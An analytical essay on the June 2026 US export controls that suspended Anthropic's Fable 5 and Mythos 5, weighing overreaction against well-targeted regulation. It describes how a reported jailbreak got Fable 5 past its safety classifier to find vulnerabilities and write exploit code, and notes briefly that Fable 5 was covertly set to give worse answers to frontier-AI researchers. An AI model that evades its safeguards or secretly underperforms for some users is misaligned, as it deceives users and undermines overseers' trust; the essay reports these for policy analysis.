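# Overreaction and well-targeted regulation of dangerous AI models: how to tell them apart

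## The suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. By 2026 the leading ones could find security holes in software and write code to exploit them, and governments had begun to treat these models as a matter of national security. A government can be right about the danger of such a model and still restrict it badly. A restriction is blunt if it stops far more activity than the danger requires, or treats careful and careless developers alike. It is well targeted if its scope, strength and duration follow from a danger that somebody has stated and tested. An overreaction is a response to a real danger that is worse overall than another response available at the time.

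This problem was mostly hypothetical for AI models until 12 June 2026, when the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two new models from the San Francisco company Anthropic. Export controls require a government licence before an item or technology may go abroad or to a foreign person. By the end of that evening, Anthropic had switched both models off for every customer. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government had explicitly stepped in to limit the release of a frontier model. Commerce withdrew the order eighteen days later.

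Most of the technical detail about the suspension comes from Anthropic, which had just filed to list its shares and had a strong incentive to make the flaw look small. Much of the government's account comes from officials who spoke anonymously.

### One model, two releases

Anthropic released both models on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model but have different safeguards, which are the measures a developer adds to make a model hard to misuse, such as refusal training, filters, monitoring and access limits. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards. For Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's launch post, the company lifted the safeguards in some areas and offered the model only to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers. They got it through Project Glasswing, a programme in which vetted organisations use Anthropic's models to find and patch vulnerabilities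 in their own software. This kind of release is usually called trusted access.

Neither side thought the model was harmless without safeguards. When Anthropic introduced an earlier Mythos model in April, it withheld it from the public because, according to Herrera and Nolan, the model could find unknown vulnerabilities in code that human experts had examined for decades, then chain them into working attacks on its own. In its later account, *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic rates Mythos 5 above every other model at this work and above all but the most skilled human experts. In June the two sides disagreed about whether Fable 5's safeguards worked, and how much it mattered if they failed in one place.

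Those safeguards come in layers. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests. A safety classifier, which is a smaller AI system, then checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answers instead. Anthropic said that at launch this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average. Anthropic also reviews past use for patterns of abuse, which is why it required Fable 5 customers to let it retain their data for thirty days.

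The company also set the classifier to flag many requests that are probably innocent. On a scale of security-related requests from plainly benign to plainly criminal, with ambiguous cases in between, Anthropic put the cut-off well inside the benign end. It calls the range between the cut-off and the ambiguous cases a safety margin. Someone who gets slightly past the classifier therefore reaches tasks that were unlikely to hurt anyone. The drawback is that the model often refuses requests from honest programmers.

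A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour, while a universal jailbreak unlocks a whole class of them and, in Fable 5's case, would give anyone access to much of what Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic said at launch that it did not expect the safeguards to resist every jailbreak. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) added that testers, including the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had spent thousands of hours on the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. As the blogger thezvi points out in *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable*, the model card, the technical document Anthropic published with the model, gives a slightly less favourable picture. It records that AISI achieved a substantial jailbreak and reported progress towards a universal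 one.

### From Amazon's finding to the order

Anthropic and the Trump administration had already fallen out earlier in the year over a Pentagon contract, because Anthropic wanted to rule out the use of its models for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The administration then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labelled the company a supply chain risk.

A second dispute was over who could use Mythos. Officials had approved a list of 111 organisations, many of them overseas. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about fifty more, and they suspected one of these, a South Korean telecommunications firm, of ties to China. A person close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the company cut the firm off quickly once the government asked. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reported that, according to the White House, this was when the administration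 first threatened export controls. The Washington Post reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) was also pressing for emergency controls before Fable 5 came out. So officials were already considering export controls before anyone had found a flaw in Fable 5.

Researchers at Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, found the flaw. They got Fable 5 to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Amazon told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also told the White House and then Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had been running the administration's response to Mythos.

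It is unclear why Jassy did so. Herrera and Nolan's sources say that he brought it up on a call about something else, while Cai and Haslett (2026) were told for their Politico report, *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours that led the White House to slap*, that Amazon was responding to the administration's request for feedback. Jassy also told Bessent that he worried about the hacking skills of all frontier models, which makes it harder to know how much this one finding alarmed him. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), at least five other companies, which Axios did not name, called officials that evening and the next morning. Anthropic understood that the government had received only one potential jailbreak.

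On Friday morning Bessent, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and others met to decide what to do. About half a dozen senior officials, in various combinations, then spoke with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in three calls, according to Cai and Haslett. Amodei thought there had been a misunderstanding. He argued that the bypass was specific and carried far less risk than a broad jailbreak. Cairncross and Bessent were not persuaded. A White House official said that they had run Amazon's findings past the NSA and felt they had "proof". It is hard to tell from outside what that proof was. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told PBS that officials had released little about what Amazon's people had found.

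The order reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, in a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was an "is informed" letter, which the Commerce Department uses to tell a company that it now needs a licence for a specified transaction. Lutnick cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but lawyers soon questioned whether the act authorizes such an order. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export, re-export or in-country transfer of the Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere in the world, even Anthropic's own employees.

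That last part relies on the concept of a deemed export. US law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign person inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Releasing it to a French engineer in San Francisco, for example, counts as exporting it to France.

The order allowed Americans to keep using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, so any session might have been an unlicensed export. The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone by about 10 p.m. and left its other models running.

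The rule was about foreigners, but its effect on everyone was probably intended. *New nugget in our latest story on the Anthropic Fable saga*, a post by a Wall Street Journal reporter, relays an exchange from that Friday in which Amodei told Lutnick that the ban meant Anthropic could not have the model out, and Lutnick replied, "That's the point." If he did say it, the nationality rule was a way of getting the model taken down, and the order should be judged as a takedown.

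### The return, and its terms

Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington by Sunday 14 June. According to Herrera and Nolan, the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. Officials also turned down a British request for an exemption. thezvi's *The Once And Future Fable #3* quotes press reports in which one of these officials called the idea of exempting any single country "completely illogical".

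Lutnick first eased the restrictions on 26 June. He wrote in a new letter that talks had made significant progress and that Anthropic could give Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations without a licence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that the list had more than 100 US institutions, including companies and government agencies. The permission also covered foreign staff at those organisations and at Anthropic. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported, and he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

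Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. The order makes sense because the main protection on Mythos 5 is a list of approved users, which officials could read and edit. Fable 5 is protected by software, and officials had just lost confidence in it.

On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide the next day and kept negotiating wider access to Mythos 5 for its other domestic and foreign partners.

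During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new safety classifier aimed at the behaviour described in Amazon's report. The company says it blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. According to Anthropic, testers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tried the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That would be the most important independent check in the affair, since it would mean that the government's technical staff thought well even of the safeguards that the order treated as broken. But this is Anthropic's account of what CAISI concluded, so it carries less weight than a statement from CAISI would. Anthropic also does not say when the new classifier was ready, so it is unclear how much of the eighteen days went into the repair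 and how much into bargaining.

Lutnick's letter of 30 June recorded what Anthropic had promised in return. As Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes it, the company agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models, to work with the government on protocols, standards and releases for these models and future ones, and to tell the government about malicious activity. Anthropic's own list is more concrete:

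- designated government partners get early access to models that push the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to the safeguards, so that they can test both before a broad release;
- Anthropic notifies officials when it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, and shares the new safeguards it builds in response;
- it sets aside staff and computing power for joint research and government testing;
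- it works with the government and its competitors on a voluntary security and evaluation standard.

It also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. Neither side had such a scale on Friday 12 June, and much of that day's argument seems to have been about how serious the jailbreak was.

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic failed to keep its commitments. The law firm Spencer Fane points out in *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) that he set no criteria for doing so and offered no hearing or appeal, and that the specific terms of the commitments have not been disclosed.

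### What the two sides say happened

According to the administration, Anthropic brought the suspension on itself. ANI's *US Govt's Export Controls on Anthropic Tied to Safety Fix* (2026) reported a 13 June post on X by David Sacks, co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. Sacks said that a highly credible partner had come forward with a jailbreak and that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, but "Dario refused." He added that officials had acted reluctantly and wanted Fable 5 back on the market as soon as Anthropic had fixed the problem. Anthropic's defenders tend to overlook another of his points, that the company had itself described Mythos as something like a cyberweapon and had offered Fable 5's guardrails as the reason the public could safely have it, so it was in a poor position to dismiss a flaw in them.

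A senior official accused Anthropic of "recklessness" in comments to Fox Business. According to sources in its article *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, the company dismissed the first warnings, even though the government had made clear that this release would be the first test of the AI executive order President Trump had signed on 2 June.

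Anthropic's version is that officials panicked over very little. The company said that night that the letter gave no specifics and that the government had offered only verbal evidence of a narrow, non-universal jailbreak. It said it had looked at a demonstration and found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything. Anthropic's side also says that the government knew about the release beforehand and raised no objection. A person close to the company went further, telling Reuters for *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* that the government had approved the release.

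Bloomberg published the text of the 12 June letter, and reporters saw the letters of 26 and 30 June, so the scope of the order, the shutdown and the conditions for lifting it are documented. The existence of the bypass is also clear. Anthropic concedes that the technique reached a behaviour that its safeguards normally block out of caution, which makes it a jailbreak, though on this description a minor one. In his later post, thezvi argues that there was no jailbreak, only a model doing its job, but Anthropic's account does not support him.

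The central technical dispute is over how minor the workaround was. Fox Business reported that it opened the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model, while Anthropic says it exposed none of them. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, is the one outsider on record as having read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. Her account calls for some caution because Anthropic chose her and gave her the report. Still, she has described what the researchers did under her own name and in enough detail to check, and officials have offered the public nothing comparable in reply.

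Accounts also differ on what the government asked for. Sacks says the demand was "fix or withdraw", and Herrera and Nolan report it in the same terms. The officials who spoke to Axios and Politico describe spending hours trying to get Anthropic to pause or pull the model, and don't mention a fix. People close to Anthropic remember only an instruction to take it down. The difference matters because Amodei could easily have refused to pull the model within the afternoon but been willing to patch it. Some press accounts say officials wanted a guarantee against all future jailbreaks, which no developer could have given. On 30 June, officials settled for a block on this technique and some promises about future ones.

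In both accounts, officials wanted Fable 5 offline on Friday afternoon, and Anthropic kept it running until the letter arrived. Even thezvi, who thinks the order was absurd, says the company should have taken the model down.

The ninety-minute deadline is the best-known detail of the episode and one of the least certain. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company ninety minutes to remove both models, giving no reason beyond a "national security threat". The Decoder and Spencer Fane instead treat the ninety minutes as time to comply with the written order, which came that evening. Axios's version fits better. Anthropic says that the order took effect immediately, which leaves no room for a grace period, and the models stayed up until about 10 p.m., well after a ninety-minute deadline starting with the 5:21 p.m. letter would have expired. Most likely,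 someone delivered a spoken ultimatum at about 1 p.m., it expired at 2:30, and the letter followed about three hours later. However, the reports that give a source for the deadline all attribute it to people on Anthropic's side.

A senior White House official told Politico that export controls were a last resort after "begging them for hours". An updated version of the article, *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), quotes a person close to Anthropic as saying there was no begging or asking, "just a declared 90 minute deadline". Both accounts could describe the same afternoon, since more than four hours passed between the one o'clock call and the letter, enough time for an ultimatum and then a good deal of pleading.

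The complaint that the government gave Anthropic no details may well be accurate, but Anthropic's executives knew roughly what the concern was by the time of Friday's calls. Amazon had already told the company about the bypass, and during the calls the executives argued that Amazon's finding was simple and easy to reproduce elsewhere.

A last difficulty is that officials gave several reasons for the order, and each concern would be resolved by a different event. Sacks tied the order to the jailbreak. Reuters reported that Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (Axios, 2026) cites an official who said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, perhaps within weeks. *White House's export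 limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that officials acted partly because they suspected a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. A better classifier would help with the jailbreak but do little about the other concerns.

The government's case that the order was well targeted would be much stronger if someone showed that the bypass let people do serious harm they could not otherwise have done, and that only taking both models away from everyone would have stopped them. The case would be much weaker if the bypass enabled only routine work, or if a few days' notice to build the classifier that Anthropic built anyway would have dealt with the same danger. Whether officials or the company behaved worse on the phone doesn't settle the question, because officials can overreact to a stubborn company, and an order without warning may be the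 best option they have at the time.

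## Why a real danger does not justify every response

Many of the people who condemned the suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 agreed that the model behind them was dangerous. Anthropic agreed too, and had kept an earlier Mythos model from the public for that reason. The critics objected to the step from "this model is dangerous" to "so the order was right". Their argument runs as follows:

1. The model is dangerous.
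2. A government should impose a restriction only if it does better than the other available responses, after counting the restriction's own costs.
3. The danger alone does not show that the restriction does better.
4. So someone can accept the danger and reject the restriction.

Support in Washington for the first premise had wavered before June. Dean Ball, a policy analyst, recounts the history in *Leviathan Waking*, an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. After Anthropic announced the first Mythos model in April, David Sacks suggested that the company had a "boy who cried wolf" problem. A few weeks later, Sacks put OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at about the level of Mythos and praised OpenAI for making it widely available. By June he was defending an order that took Fable 5 away from everyone. By then both sides accepted the premise, at least for the model without its safeguards.

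The argument depends mostly on its second premise. "Does better" has to cover everything that matters about a response, including the attacks it prevents, the work it stops and the example it sets. The premise requires people to compare responses on all of these, though not to put a price on them. Some people will reject the premise because they reject any such comparison, such as those who think the state may never order a company to withdraw software, or those who think certain dangers must be stopped whatever the consequences.

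A fair comparison also has to use alternatives that were available at the time. Ball's remedy for the wider problem is a law passed by Congress, which was not an option for Commerce Secretary Lutnick that Friday afternoon. In *The Once And Future Fable*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, suggested a more immediate option, a stricter filter. If Fable 5 was answering about 95% of requests itself, the filter might lower that to 90% for a while, which he thought far better than zero. Anthropic eventually did roughly this. But if Sacks is right that Amodei refused to fix the flaw, a voluntary fix wasn't available that Friday, and the right comparison is with an order to fix it by a set date.

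As for the third premise, the size of a danger limits how much good a restriction can do, but it does not show how much of the danger the restriction removes, what burdens it imposes, or whether a less burdensome measure would remove nearly as much. Ball illustrates this with a story about a country with a drug industry but no drug regulator. A company there develops a drug that cures a major cancer at one dose and kills at a slightly higher one. At first it restricts the drug to approved patients while it studies the drug's safety. Then it releases the drug without using the government's new voluntary testing programme, and a handful of patients are hospitalised, though none dies. The company argues that the drug's benefit to millions outweighs these cases. Officials answer that people are in hospital, and they ban the drug indefinitely.

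The officials in Ball's story are right that the drug harms patients, but they never ask how many people the ban will kill or whether a lower dose would be enough. The story is generous to the government because it includes known victims, and nobody has publicly identified a victim of the Fable 5 bypass. But it is unfair to the government in comparing jailbreaks to side effects, because hackers deliberately look for weaknesses in a safeguard and can share a good jailbreak with others.

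People with different politics accepted the danger but rejected the order. *Welcome to the AGI era of AI governance* grants that the jailbreak raised a "legitimate cybersecurity concern", but predicts that banning the export of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) will do the United States lasting harm. In its statement *On Fable and Export Controls* (2026), the security community AI Village accepts that states may regulate AI companies but asks them to do it more transparently. In Lawfare, Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that export controls cannot stop the spread of frontier AI, but that the United States could regulate it better at home. Deciding whether the June order was an overreaction still requires comparing it with the alternatives.

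### An invented example

Suppose a model has a 1% chance of causing 10,000 units of harm over the next year. The unit is arbitrary, but it is the same for harms and costs. These figures are invented and are not estimates for Fable 5.

If nobody does anything, the expected harm is 1% of 10,000, or 100 units. A narrow fix removes 80% of that harm but loses 5 units of usefulness, for a total loss of 20 + 5 = 25 units. A full suspension removes only 90% of the harm, because thieves or insiders might still get at the model, and loses 40 units of usefulness, for a total loss of 10 + 40 = 50 units.

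| Response | Cost of the measure | Expected harm it removes | Total at a 1% chance | Total at a 10% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0% | 100 | 1,000 |
| Narrow fix | 5 | 80% | 25 | 205 |
| Full suspension | 40 | 90% | 50 | 140 |

At a 1% chance, the suspension is an overreaction. It halves the total compared with doing nothing, so an official could truthfully say that it made the country safer and was worth the cost, but the fix would have brought the total down to 25. At a 10% chance, the suspension's total is 65 units lower than the fix's, because preventing the extra tenth of the harm is now worth much more than the suspension's extra cost.

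Both measures come to 75 at 3.5%, and suspension is the better of the two only above that figure. But suspension becomes better than doing nothing at a little over 0.4%. Between those two figures, anyone who compares suspension only with doing nothing will approve of it even though the other measure is better.

The quality of the alternative matters as much as the probability. Suppose the chance is still 1%, but the fix removes only half of the harm. The fix's total rises to 55, which makes the suspension slightly better. If nobody can build a fix, the suspension is much better. Much of the June dispute was of this kind. The two sides disagreed about how much danger the bypass added and, on some accounts, about whether one patch would be enough, so they could have disagreed about the suspension even if they had agreed about how to weigh safety against cost.

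Real officials don't have a table like this, and it matters who supplies the numbers. Ball borrows the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's distinction between democratic and technical questions. Voters and politicians should answer the democratic questions, such as how much catastrophic risk a country will tolerate and how much usefulness it will give up for safety. In the example, they decide how many units each kind of harm is worth. Technical questions include how severe a jailbreak is and whether a fix removes 80% or 50% of the harm. Ball thinks White House officials were badly placed to answer these technical questions because they had little time, little technical background and a settled dislike of the company.

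Ball accepts some role for politics in AI. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic had set it up to give worse answers, without saying so, to people doing research on frontier language models. Users objected, and the company soon backed down. Ball says nobody needed a test to see that this was unfair, and he thinks political processes handle that kind of question reasonably well.

### Overreaction, mistake, bad faith and under-reaction

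An official who believes the chance of disaster is 10%, when the evidence supports 1%, will suspend the model in the example. The official has compared the options correctly but started from a wrong number. If the official could have obtained better evidence, the suspension was an overreaction caused by a mistake. If the best evidence available at the time supported 10%, and the lower figure emerged only later, the official chose well and was unlucky. If the danger never existed, the episode was a false alarm.

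An official can also estimate the risk correctly and still overreact by failing to examine the proposed remedy. Better testing would not help in that case, but it might help to require officials to explain in writing why a milder measure would not be enough.

Whether an order was made in bad faith depends on the government's motive. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, sets out both sides in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026). He says that from Anthropic's perspective the order looks "at best like an overreaction" and at worst like part of a campaign to punish the company. He writes that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it as vindicating the Pentagon's earlier break with Anthropic, and that the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable cyber capabilities. Ball called the order "baffling" because the same administration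 that thought the United States should sell advanced AI chips to China was now cutting off Britain.

These facts make spite more plausible but don't establish it. Mowshowitz thought the order showed malice, a deep misunderstanding of jailbreaks, or both, and said he did not know how much the Pentagon quarrel had to do with it. Motive doesn't settle whether the order was an overreaction, because officials can pick the best or the worst available measure whatever their motives.

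Under-reaction fails the same test. At a 10% chance, an official who chooses the fix over a suspension leaves the country 65 units worse off. A single order can also fail in both ways. In *Anthropic’s Fable and the State of AI*, the security expert Bruce Schneier argues that the government's action "won't help" because the problem is the general rise in AI capabilities, not any particular model. If he is right, the order burdened one company's customers too heavily while doing too little about the danger.

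### "You asked for this"

Anthropic had campaigned for years for stricter regulation of frontier AI, and many people enjoyed seeing it subjected to export controls. In one of the posts Mowshowitz collected, Scott Morris has the company beg for regulation, receive export controls and cry "NOT LIKE THIS!" A commenter on the forum LessWrong, under *philipreal's Shortform*, argued that Anthropic and others had presented AI risk as a contest with China, so an aggressive rule against foreigners was "just deserts".

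Asking for one kind of regulation doesn't commit anybody to welcoming every other kind. Mowshowitz replied that someone who complains that the house is too cold can still complain when somebody burns it down. Ball made the point more abstractly, saying that regulation can vary in many ways and that the administration had "picked a very wrong point in that space".

Days before the June order, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay on AI policy, which Rozenshtein quotes. Amodei wanted the government to have the power to block a frontier model that posed unacceptable risks "in light of third-party assessment", with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In the June order, the government used the power he had described without those protections. Anthropic can therefore consistently object to how the government made its decision, but not to its having the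 power to take a model down.

The objection is stronger as a criticism of Anthropic's political judgement. Ball thinks the order was wrong, but he also thinks the company was naive. The executive order of 2 June expressly declined to create mandatory licensing, but he argues that in practice every frontier developer now needs explicit approval, and that a company on such bad terms with the administration should have known to be careful. Mowshowitz came to a similar view in hindsight, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *AI:AM #3* (2026), judging that Anthropic should have made some substantial sacrifice to show cooperation.

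Even if both criticisms are fair, they don't make the order any better. Anthropic's customers lost the models too, and most of them had never asked for regulation. Adam Thierer, a policy analyst who has long opposed the kind of controls that Anthropic supports, wrote in a post that Mowshowitz quotes that Anthropic had "relentlessly raised the regulatory temperature in Washington" and that many people would be tempted to say it had brought the order on itself. He still called the order outrageous on its merits. His objection carries more weight than one from Anthropic's friends because he had every reason to gloat.

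### Acting early on thin evidence

A more serious objection is that the comparison requires knowledge nobody has in an emergency. If the worst case is a catastrophe and the evidence is thin, waiting for good estimates may mean acting too late. On this view, a government should act first, with a blunt measure if necessary, and refine it later.

Environmental lawyers have argued about this idea for decades under the name of the precautionary principle. A mild version appears in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone "cost-effective measures". The Wingspread Statement, which a group of scientists, lawyers and activists issued in 1998, goes further by putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky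 activity.

Cass Sunstein, an American legal scholar, attacked the stronger kind of precautionary principle in *Laws of Fear* (2005). He argued mainly that it gives no guidance, because both acting and not acting carry risks. Strict testing of medicines protects some patients from bad drugs while others die waiting for good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. A principle that forbids every step with a chance of grave harm will often forbid the precaution as well. Sunstein thought people overlook this because they notice only some of the risks, usually the vivid ones, and pay little attention to how likely they are.

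His point applies to a model that finds security holes. Defenders need the same ability as attackers, so switching the model off leaves open some holes that defenders would have closed. "Better safe than sorry" therefore doesn't settle whether to switch it off, because either choice carries a danger.

Sunstein's critics have good answers, though. In *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006), the philosopher Stephen Gardiner limits the principle to cases that meet conditions he takes from John Rawls. Decision-makers must have no reliable probabilities, they must care relatively little about gains beyond what the safe option offers, and the alternatives must include an outcome they cannot accept. Gardiner adds that the threat must be realistic. When these conditions hold, it is reasonable to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

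Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), answers the charge of paralysis by requiring consistency. A precaution fails if the principle that recommends it would also condemn it, and governments should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass. Noah Sachs, in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (2011), defends even the strong version as a presumption that a maker can overcome with evidence of safety, much as drug companies do. Sunstein himself accepts special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as regulators consider the cost.

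So the careful versions of the principle still compare responses, but they change how the comparison works when evidence is poor, and this can change the answer. In the invented example, poor evidence can change the answer even without a special principle. Suppose officials think the chance of disaster is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, which averages 5.5%. The fix now comes to 115 and the suspension to 95, so the blunt measure is right even though the danger may well turn out to be small.

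However, the same example favours keeping a suspension short. Suppose the chance is 1% again, but engineers need a tenth of the year to build the fix. If the model stays up until the fix is ready, the total for the year is 33. If it is suspended only for that period, and the cost of a suspension is proportional to its length, the total is 28. Suspending it for the whole year still costs 50. An abrupt shutdown also has costs that don't depend on its length, such as customers who never come back. If these exceed 5 units, the short suspension costs more than leaving the model up until the fix is ready.

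This is the best case for what the government did in June. The UK's AI Security Institute had reported progress towards a universal jailbreak, so a much worse failure than the one Amazon found was realistic. On that basis, taking Fable 5 offline for a few days while engineers worked on a better filter could have been sensible. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* calls the shutdown reckless but concedes that an export control can buy time and that time "is worth something". But Gardiner's second condition fits badly, because defenders had a good deal to lose when the models were taken offline. One White House official also said that officials had "proof", and they did not publicly argue that they lacked reliable probabilities and were buying time to get them.

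### Is any show of state power worth having?

Liron Shapira, who hosts the YouTube channel Doom Debates, welcomed the order even though he agreed with most of the critics' points. "I'm a simple man. I see AI getting paused," he writes in *Why I'm Happy the US Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the transcript of a livestream from 16 June. He calls the suspension a "clown show" carried out for bad motives and without any thought for China or a treaty. But he values the precedent because, in his view, technology companies had thought themselves untouchable, and now nobody can say that a government would never stop an AI model.

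Shapira's reasons have little to do with Fable 5, which he had hardly missed. He expects AI systems eventually to outthink people in every respect and humans to lose control of them. Until then, he thinks, each new model will make life better, so no moment will feel like the right one to stop. He compares this to the flight of Icarus. He concludes that governments should get ready now to stop, and that a clumsy rehearsal is better than none.

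Shapira's objection is compatible with the central argument, because it counts the precedent as another benefit of the suspension. If the precedent is worth more than 25 units, the suspension is better than the fix even at a 1% chance. Someone who thinks human survival depends on governments being willing to halt AI will value the precedent at far more than that. The disagreement is then about whether this precedent makes a well-judged halt more likely later.

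Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who share his fears, were less sure. They have argued that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would probably kill everyone. Mowshowitz quotes the posts they wrote in response to the order. Soares took the order as evidence against the view that governments will never hinder AI, since a ban on superintelligence could arrive just as suddenly. He added that the hard part is getting leaders informed enough to act "sensibly and punctually", and he did not claim that the June order had met that standard.

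Yudkowsky wrote that he couldn't tell yet whether the order would turn out well. He saw some good in it because it weakened the belief that no government would dare tell AI companies what to do, and it might make investors more nervous about ever-larger models. His objections were that it was selective and that somebody would likely overrule it. He would have welcomed an international treaty to stop further escalation, but called anything short of that complicated. He also asked people to stop assuming he was celebrating.

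Mowshowitz mostly agrees with Shapira. In *The Once And Future Fable #2* (2026), he allows that the silver lining "might be large", because the order went well beyond what nearly all safety advocates had dared to propose. But unlike Shapira, he concludes that if governments will act in a crisis whether or not they have a good method ready, somebody needs to work one out beforehand. He also replies that bad things usually have bad effects, and people should not count on them turning out well.

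Judd Rosenblatt, who runs the AI company AE Studio, was closer to Shapira's side. According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary, he argues that people who work on AI safety should be pleased that the government is taking the subject seriously, and should build relationships with this administration before something much bigger happens. That is good advice about how to treat officials, and people who follow it can still tell those officials that they chose the wrong measure.

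Yudkowsky's worry that the order would be overruled proved sound, since Commerce itself withdrew it after eighteen days. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) calls the administration's approach volatile and says it undercuts safety and governance worldwide. The precedent shows that Washington can switch off a frontier model within hours and may reverse the decision within a month. Shapira's argument depends only on the power to switch a model off, but a lasting pause also requires the government not to reverse itself. Whether the episode made the public more or less willing to support regulation is a separate empirical question.

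### The company would say that

Almost every company that faces a costly rule calls it excessive. Anthropic had a share listing ahead, so it would have had reason to use the word "overreaction" however serious the flaw was. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) presents both sides of the dilemma. Leaving these decisions to companies means trusting firms with enormous commercial incentives, while leaving them to governments may mean secret decisions with little public approval.

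Discounting what Anthropic says about its own case is sensible, but it doesn't show that the order was right. Officials have interests too. They had spent months in conflict with the company, and after taking down a product that millions of people used, they needed the threat to have been serious.

The comparison helps here because it replaces a complaint with questions that people outside the company can answer. An outside tester can check whether the bypass works on a real system, whether another public model can do the same thing, and how many attacks a new filter stops. In June outsiders mostly couldn't check these things, because nobody had published the evidence. Transformer points out that Anthropic and Sacks gave accounts that cannot both be true, and that readers couldn't tell from public information which was false.

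Some critics had less to gain. Schneier and Thierer had no evident stake in Anthropic's sales. Ball is hardly disinterested. According to River Page's profile of him for The Free Press, he spent much of 2025 advising the White House on emerging technologies, and around the time of the suspension he announced that he was joining OpenAI. OpenAI competes with Anthropic and might profit from its troubles, but it could also face the same treatment. His White House work also makes it hard to dismiss him as an enemy of the administration. All three critics relied on public information, so their agreement is better evidence of how the government decided than of how dangerous the bypass was.

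Mowshowitz thought the order plainly foolish, but he wrote that nobody could rule out a real emergency until someone had verified the technical claims. He expects that a company will one day insist that everything is fine and be "very, very wrong". This is also a warning for people who took Anthropic's side, because a public that has learned to believe developers whenever they complain of overreaction would be badly prepared.

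### Regulating only uses

Some people reject comparing restrictions on models at all, because they think the government should not control what developers release and should instead go after those who do harm with it. flyingpenguin's *Fable Export Control Is Bully Economics*, a blog post about the case, describes this as Washington's standing doctrine, which is to "prosecute the use and the user" and leave the tool alone.

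One argument for this position is that general-purpose models are useful to both attackers and defenders. A rule against the model therefore affects all its users, most of whom have done nothing wrong, while a rule against breaking into computers affects only the attackers.

Another argument is that officials predict badly. In an article written before the suspension, the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, recalls that OpenAI once worried that GPT-2, a simple text generator by current standards, was too dangerous to release. It also points out that the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic shortly before the government found it wanted Mythos for its own cyber defence. Cato accepts that Mythos may carry risks, but argues that heavy-handed regulation could have worse consequences. It prefers light, narrowly targeted rules, so it doesn't go as far as the pure use-only view.

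When 80,000 Hours asked Ball how he could worry about AI and still oppose most attempts to regulate it, he said that people might lock themselves into a bad arrangement and so cause the outcome they wanted to avoid.

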